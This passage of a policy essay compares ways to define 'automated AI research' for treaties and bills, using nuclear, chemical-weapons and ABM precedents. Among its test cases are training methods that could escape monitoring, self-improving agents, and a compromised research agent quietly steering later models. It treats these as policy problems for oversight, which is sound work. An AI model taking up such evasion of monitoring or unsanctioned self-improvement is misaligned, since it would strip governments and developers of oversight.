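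Article 18 of the protocol defines that research as activities "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of a listed stage, such as enriching uranium, making fuel, building reactors or reprocessing spent fuel. The article excludes theoretical and basic science, as well as work on medical and agricultural uses of radioactive material, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance.

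An AI version could replace enrichment and reprocessing with model design, training methods and training data, but the exclusions would be harder to copy. Inspectors lose little by ignoring theories of isotope separation, because a physicist with a new one still needs years of engineering and a factory to enrich uranium. An AI researcher may be able to test a new theory of how models learn the same afternoon. Excluding improved maintenance would exempt the engineers in the earlier example, who got a developer 15 per cent more training from the same chips through quicker restarts and more frequent saves.

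Article 18 also covers only what a country must report. In 2004, after its protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The disclosure was embarrassing, but nobody attacked the laboratory. A country that interprets Article 18 too broadly sends the IAEA some unnecessary reports, but one that interprets a MAIM boundary too broadly might sabotage someone else's data centre.

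The MIRI draft treaty uses a list for a stricter purpose. Article VIII restricts only research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and the work on chip manufacturing and design that MIRI fears would defeat inspection. Research on specific applications stays legal.

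The entry on training methods covers improvements that would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. A routine that saves 1 per cent does neither. But a developer could make 109 such savings one after another, none of which the entry covers, and cut the computation to about a third, roughly what better algorithms achieve in a year.

Scher and colleagues deal better with work that crosses borders. Their draft forbids countries to assist prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. In their example, a company in one country hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third, and all three countries are responsible. They also don't limit the list to machine learning, today's dominant approach to AI, because researchers could then develop a different kind of AI that the treaty didn't cover. The ABM Treaty left a similar opening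 when it defined missile defences by the technology of 1972.

### A test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and its type and amount fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the *general purpose criterion*, allows chlorine for water treatment but prohibits it in a bomb.

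The convention also has schedules, which are lists of chemicals for inspectors to watch. But a chemical can be a weapon without being on them. When attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, they used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on any schedule. The attack still broke the convention because of what the attackers used the chemical for. The members later added Novichok agents to the schedules, with effect from June 2020.

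An AI boundary in this style would count all AI work unless the developer intended it for another purpose and its type and scale fitted that purpose. It would cover the 1 per cent routine and techniques not yet invented.

The difficulty is finding out what somebody intends. Quantity helps with chemicals, since a laboratory that studies antidotes needs grams of nerve agent and would struggle to justify a tonne. But the most valuable product of AI research may be a page of code, and an inspector can't infer intent from its length.

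The purpose of even a huge building can be ambiguous. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, but exempted radars for tracking objects in space. In 1983 American satellites found a very large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that it violated the treaty.

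At least one AI company already applies a purpose test to its customers. Willison (2026) quotes a document that Anthropic published with its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. It describes new measures to make Claude less effective at requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning the development of leading language models. Its examples are building pre-training pipelines, writing software that spreads training over many chips, and designing AI chips. To avoid speeding up its rivals, a leading developer thus restricted help with infrastructure and chip design as well as training methods. Anthropic benefits commercially from the restriction, which makes the list weaker evidence of what is dangerous. Enforcing the restriction also requires guessing a customer's aim from a request, and a student could ask the same question as a rival laboratory.

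### A test of effect

States can also set the boundary without listing activities, by how much progress would slow if the human staff left. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence calls AI research fully automated when the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 per cent. It describes that figure as "pretty arbitrary".

The 25 per cent line for full automation falls somewhat beyond parity, the second of three milestones. At *adequacy*, AI systems can make at least some progress without people. No major industry has reached that point. Tractors add a lot to the harvest, for example, but they would stand still if everyone stopped farming. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, the work would go faster without people.

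One view is that AI research is close to adequacy, the point where agents could just manage it without people, but probably not there yet. Agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. It would be hard to notice when they reach adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to agents that could barely manage it.

This definition has advantages for a threshold. It makes no difference whether an engineer's work is called research or infrastructure, because the engineer leaves either way. The author also gives AI *production*, which includes chips, factories and power plants, its own three milestones, so slow progress in chip factories can't hide fast progress in research.

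However, the test measures how much a company depends on people, and a rival may care more about how fast the company moves. Suppose AI agents have raised the yearly gain of a laboratory's models on some benchmark from 10 points to 50, and the gain would fall to 25 if the staff left. That is a 50 per cent slowdown, so the laboratory has not crossed the line, but it would progress two and a half times as fast without its staff as it once did with them. A slower laboratory whose gain would fall from 10 points to 8 without its staff has crossed it.

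A company could also make its staff indispensable on purpose. If only employees had permission to start a large training run, firing them would halt progress, however little they contributed to the research.

Nobody will fire a company's researchers to find out how well its agents do research without them. Managers could send the researchers on leave for a month, but the agents would spend that month carrying out plans that people had made, and the effects of losing human judgement might appear only later. A foreign government couldn't run even this experiment.

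Drafters also cannot apply the test to each activity separately, because every activity could pass while research as a whole fails. Suppose that removing the people from any one of five activities would slow progress by 20 per cent, and that each activity therefore passes as automated. If the losses multiply, removing the people from all five would leave 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the original speed.

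### Who does the work, and with how much computing power

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would measure automation by who does the work. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, federal evaluators could request developers' own figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review. Evaluators would also test directly whether a model can do AI research by itself. The bill sets no threshold, but a drafter could base one on those estimates.

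IFP suggests that companies publish how much computing power they use for experiments that AI designed and for experiments that people designed. These figures would depend on what counts as designing an experiment. Suppose a researcher tells a group of agents to make training cheaper, and the agents plan and run 500 experiments. The company could honestly attribute none of the computing power for these experiments to AI if designing means choosing the question, or all of it if designing means planning the runs.

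"Human review" is just as elastic, since a reviewer can read every line of code or approve it unread.

A drafter could add a minimum amount of computing power to spare small projects. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations. They would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

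They favour numbers partly because numbers prevent arguments over words, and cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But that limit led to arguments over measurement. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, while many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of the explosions from their tremors. Computing power in a foreign data centre would be harder to measure than those tremors.

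### A standing body that redraws the line

All these texts go out of date, so the MIRI draft also creates a Research Controls division to revise its list, with a representative from every member state. The division would sort restricted research into *controlled* work, which may continue under monitoring, and *prohibited* work. Researchers, companies and governments could ask it whether a project was allowed, and it could change the definitions in response. Scher and colleagues model the division on the US agency that decides which nuclear information stays secret.

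A body like this could act much faster than a treaty conference. The director-general could change the boundary of restricted research at once if delay would pose a security risk. By comparison, the chemical schedules did not include Novichok agents until 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

An emergency change lapses after thirty days, however, unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could block approval. If an American developer found a way for agents to improve a model, and the existing list didn't cover that method, the director-general could restrict it the same week, but the United States could let the restriction lapse a month later. China could do the same for a Chinese developer. The body would therefore work best on questions where neither government had much to gain.

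The default determines whether a new technique is legal during a deadlock. Under Article VIII, research is legal until somebody restricts it, so a new technique stays legal. For training runs above 10²² operations, the draft permits only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique stays prohibited in those runs. American nuclear law has used the stricter default since 1946, when Congress made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone created it until officials released it.

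The stricter default could backfire if the automation threshold required AI to do everything on the list. Each new activity that people still did would then delay the date when the threshold was met, so a developer would welcome the deadlock.

### The six cases under each method

The table applies each method to the six cases. The list uses the wording of Article VIII. In the effect column, work counts if stopping it would visibly slow the developer's progress over the next year. In the column on who does the work, work counts if nobody reviews it and it takes more than 10²² operations. The results are judgments, and a lawyer could dispute several of them.

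| Case | Feedback test | List | Purpose | Effect | Who and how much computing | Standing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training routine | Counts | Left out | Counts | Too small to see | Left out | Counts, but late |
| Practice tasks | Count | Unclear | Count | Too small to see | Left out | Count |
| Chip layout | Counts, with a delay | Counts | Counts | None within a year | Probably left out | Counts |
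| Interpretability tool | Left out until it changes training | Left out | Left out, even afterwards | Unclear | May count | Members may disagree |
| Port | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Probably counts | Left out |
| Mathematics agent | Left out, but its model needs watching | Left out | Left out | Left out | Counts | Left out, perhaps on conditions |

The column on computing does worst, and may get all six cases wrong. Agents can time a new matrix routine on a single chip. The 100 tasks in *Envs-FORGE* took fewer than three million tokens to write. Even at ten trillion operations per token, a high estimate, that is under 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a three-hundredth of the limit. Much of the chip design work would not count toward the limit either, because layout software runs mostly on ordinary processors.

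Other work that matters less to the next model can use far more computing. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools from 2024, took at least 6 × 10²² operations, more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The mathematics agent would also exceed the limit. Renting 16 H100s for a week costs about $8,000 at $3 an hour for each chip, while a project on the scale of OpenAI's 4,000 mathematical problems would cost about a hundred times as much at the company's earlier prices. A large port could easily cost more than $8,000 too. The computing test is much better at catching large training runs and large experiments, for which MIRI designed it, but it fails here because a small job can produce a valuable improvement.

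Article VIII's list of restricted research misses routine work because the article targets dramatic advances. The list covers writing more practice tasks by a known recipe only if doing so improves a training *method*. Elsewhere the draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include generating data, but that definition applies to large training runs, not to the list.

Purpose is a good guide to five cases but fails on the interpretability tool. The safety team may sincerely build it to detect deception. A month later, the training team uses it to find which examples taught the model a useful skill, then collects more of them. The tool now speeds up development, but its original purpose hasn't changed. A drafter could ask about each later use as well, but then an inspector would have to track how every tool is used across the company. Purpose also becomes a weaker guide to the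 training routine if mathematicians discover it elsewhere with no model in mind.

The effect test misses the routine and the practice tasks because benchmarks are too noisy to show a 1 per cent gain. Adding up the effects of a year's routines, or of thousands of environments, would solve this, but somebody would need a list to decide which projects belong together. The test also misses the chip layout because of its one-year limit. A three-year limit would catch it, but the answer would take three years.

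A standing body could in principle get every case right, since its members can consider the details, but the developer would be using the new routine before anyone reported it. The interpretability tool could divide the members, because a government that fears losing control of AI wants more such tools, but one that fears being overtaken sees a rival improving its agents.

Four methods classify the mathematics agent's work correctly but don't address the danger of what else the model could do later. That requires a separate rule on which systems to monitor.

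### How recent bills and proposals sort the work

The strictest American proposal contains little about research activities. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders's office had announced earlier that month (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

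The sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition describes a finished system, and none of the six cases is one, so the permanent ban wouldn't reach them. The release also doesn't specify which activities the pause on "advanced AI development" would stop. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, a board of experts would advise the department, so the sponsors in effect chose a standing body.

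Casar came closer to a boundary when he said that the bill would halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If "instead of humans" means that AI replaces every person, a laboratory with one researcher would comply. If it means that AI does a task that a person used to do, most frontier developers would already be violating the bill. Somebody would have to choose between these readings, because the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and American courts can strike down criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand.

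Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, names more kinds of work. Its wording on internal models, as quoted by IFP, covers the "research, development, evaluation, engineering, or improvement" of advanced AI, which would include infrastructure and much safety testing. But developers would have to report a model only if it had shown that it could speed up or automate this work "when unprompted". Read literally, this exempts a model that does all of a company's research on its managers' instructions. The drafters were probably thinking of systems that act on their own initiative. In MAIM's terms, the bill addresses loss of control but not the race.

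IFP's criteria are for choosing policies, and only one helps to sort the six cases, namely that policy should target activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It would sort practice tasks by the skill they teach, so tasks in breaking into computers would count and tasks in formatting spreadsheets wouldn't. That is a sensible way to decide what to slow down first, but it is less useful for the training routine, which makes every skill easier to teach, including the dangerous ones. IFP leaves open whether a rule should select activities by their speed, by the capability they develop or in some other way. It wants CAISI to work on thresholds and on lower-risk research paths.

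Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. If activities were sorted by configuration, the same task could fall on either side of the line. For example, agents that write practice tasks for a person to approve might be routine, while agents that write the tasks, set the scores and start the training might not. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to find usable risk thresholds, and reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on its form.

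In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues propose a taxonomy of activity relevant to self-improvement. They find that no AI system that developers have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, although several leading companies say that AI writes most of their new code. They also name three things that nobody reports systematically: the share of work that AI does, the computing power used in experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. A test of who does the work needs the first two figures, and a test of effect needs the third. Until companies publish these figures, drafters can't check which laboratories would meet a given definition.

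According to the RAND paper, AI research agents have a trusted employee's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. A drafter might therefore base the boundary on what an agent can change. An agent that can edit the training code would then count even if its current job was porting code.

### Leaving the line vague

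Hendrycks and Khoja think that states can manage without a precise boundary. They argue that deterrence works by shaping a rival's view of the risks, which states can do through deliberate ambiguity or continued conversation as well as through an exact line. States could start with an imprecise line and use detailed talks to make clear how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from an early, limited act of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

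Their example of a clear violation, a fleet of AI systems that builds the next generation alone, gives the boundary a clear central case. Uncertainty about what else it covers does little harm in five of the six cases, since no government would attack a data centre over a software port or a batch of practice tasks.

The argument looks weaker from inside a government that has to decide whether to act. Let p be the chance that a rival has really automated its research, L the loss from leaving such a project alone, and W the cost of sabotaging a project that hasn't. Sabotage makes sense only if

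p > W / (W + L)

If L is four times W, the government should act when p exceeds 20 per cent. Suppose two analysts agree that agents at a foreign laboratory write all the code and training data while people choose the experiments. One thinks that engineering and data are the dangerous part and puts p at 90 per cent. The other thinks that choosing experiments is essential and puts p at 5 per cent. They give opposite advice despite agreeing on the facts, and the government still has to choose between them even if the public line is vague.

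If the government settles on a precise line in private but stays vague in public, its rival can't tell which methods to avoid, so the threat can't steer the rival toward less alarming ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters in any case. A training run that fails for no obvious reason may well discourage a developer, but the developer learns nothing from it about where the boundary is. The cause could be a bug, and a laboratory that was automating its data, chips and experiments at the same time couldn't tell which had provoked the attack. To use sabotage as a message, the attacker has to claim responsibility and explain the reason, which means putting at least part of the boundary into words.

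Talks can help clarify a boundary, but they don't prevent every dispute over it. The ABM Treaty set up a commission where American and Soviet officials met regularly to discuss unclear points, and in 1978 they agreed on a more exact meaning for one disputed phrase about testing. Even so, the Soviet Union later called its Krasnoyarsk radar a space tracker, and the United States reinterpreted the treaty in 1985. IFP wants the United States to use its new talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, which would at least give both governments a shared text to refer to when they disagree.

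A state could also match its response to how clear the case is. If it suspected a rival's laboratory of automating most of its work, it could demand an explanation or an inspection under a loose definition, because a mistake would do the rival little harm. It could reserve sabotage for cases that fit every reasonable definition. But by the time a laboratory's work fits all of them, it may already have done much of what the state wanted to prevent.
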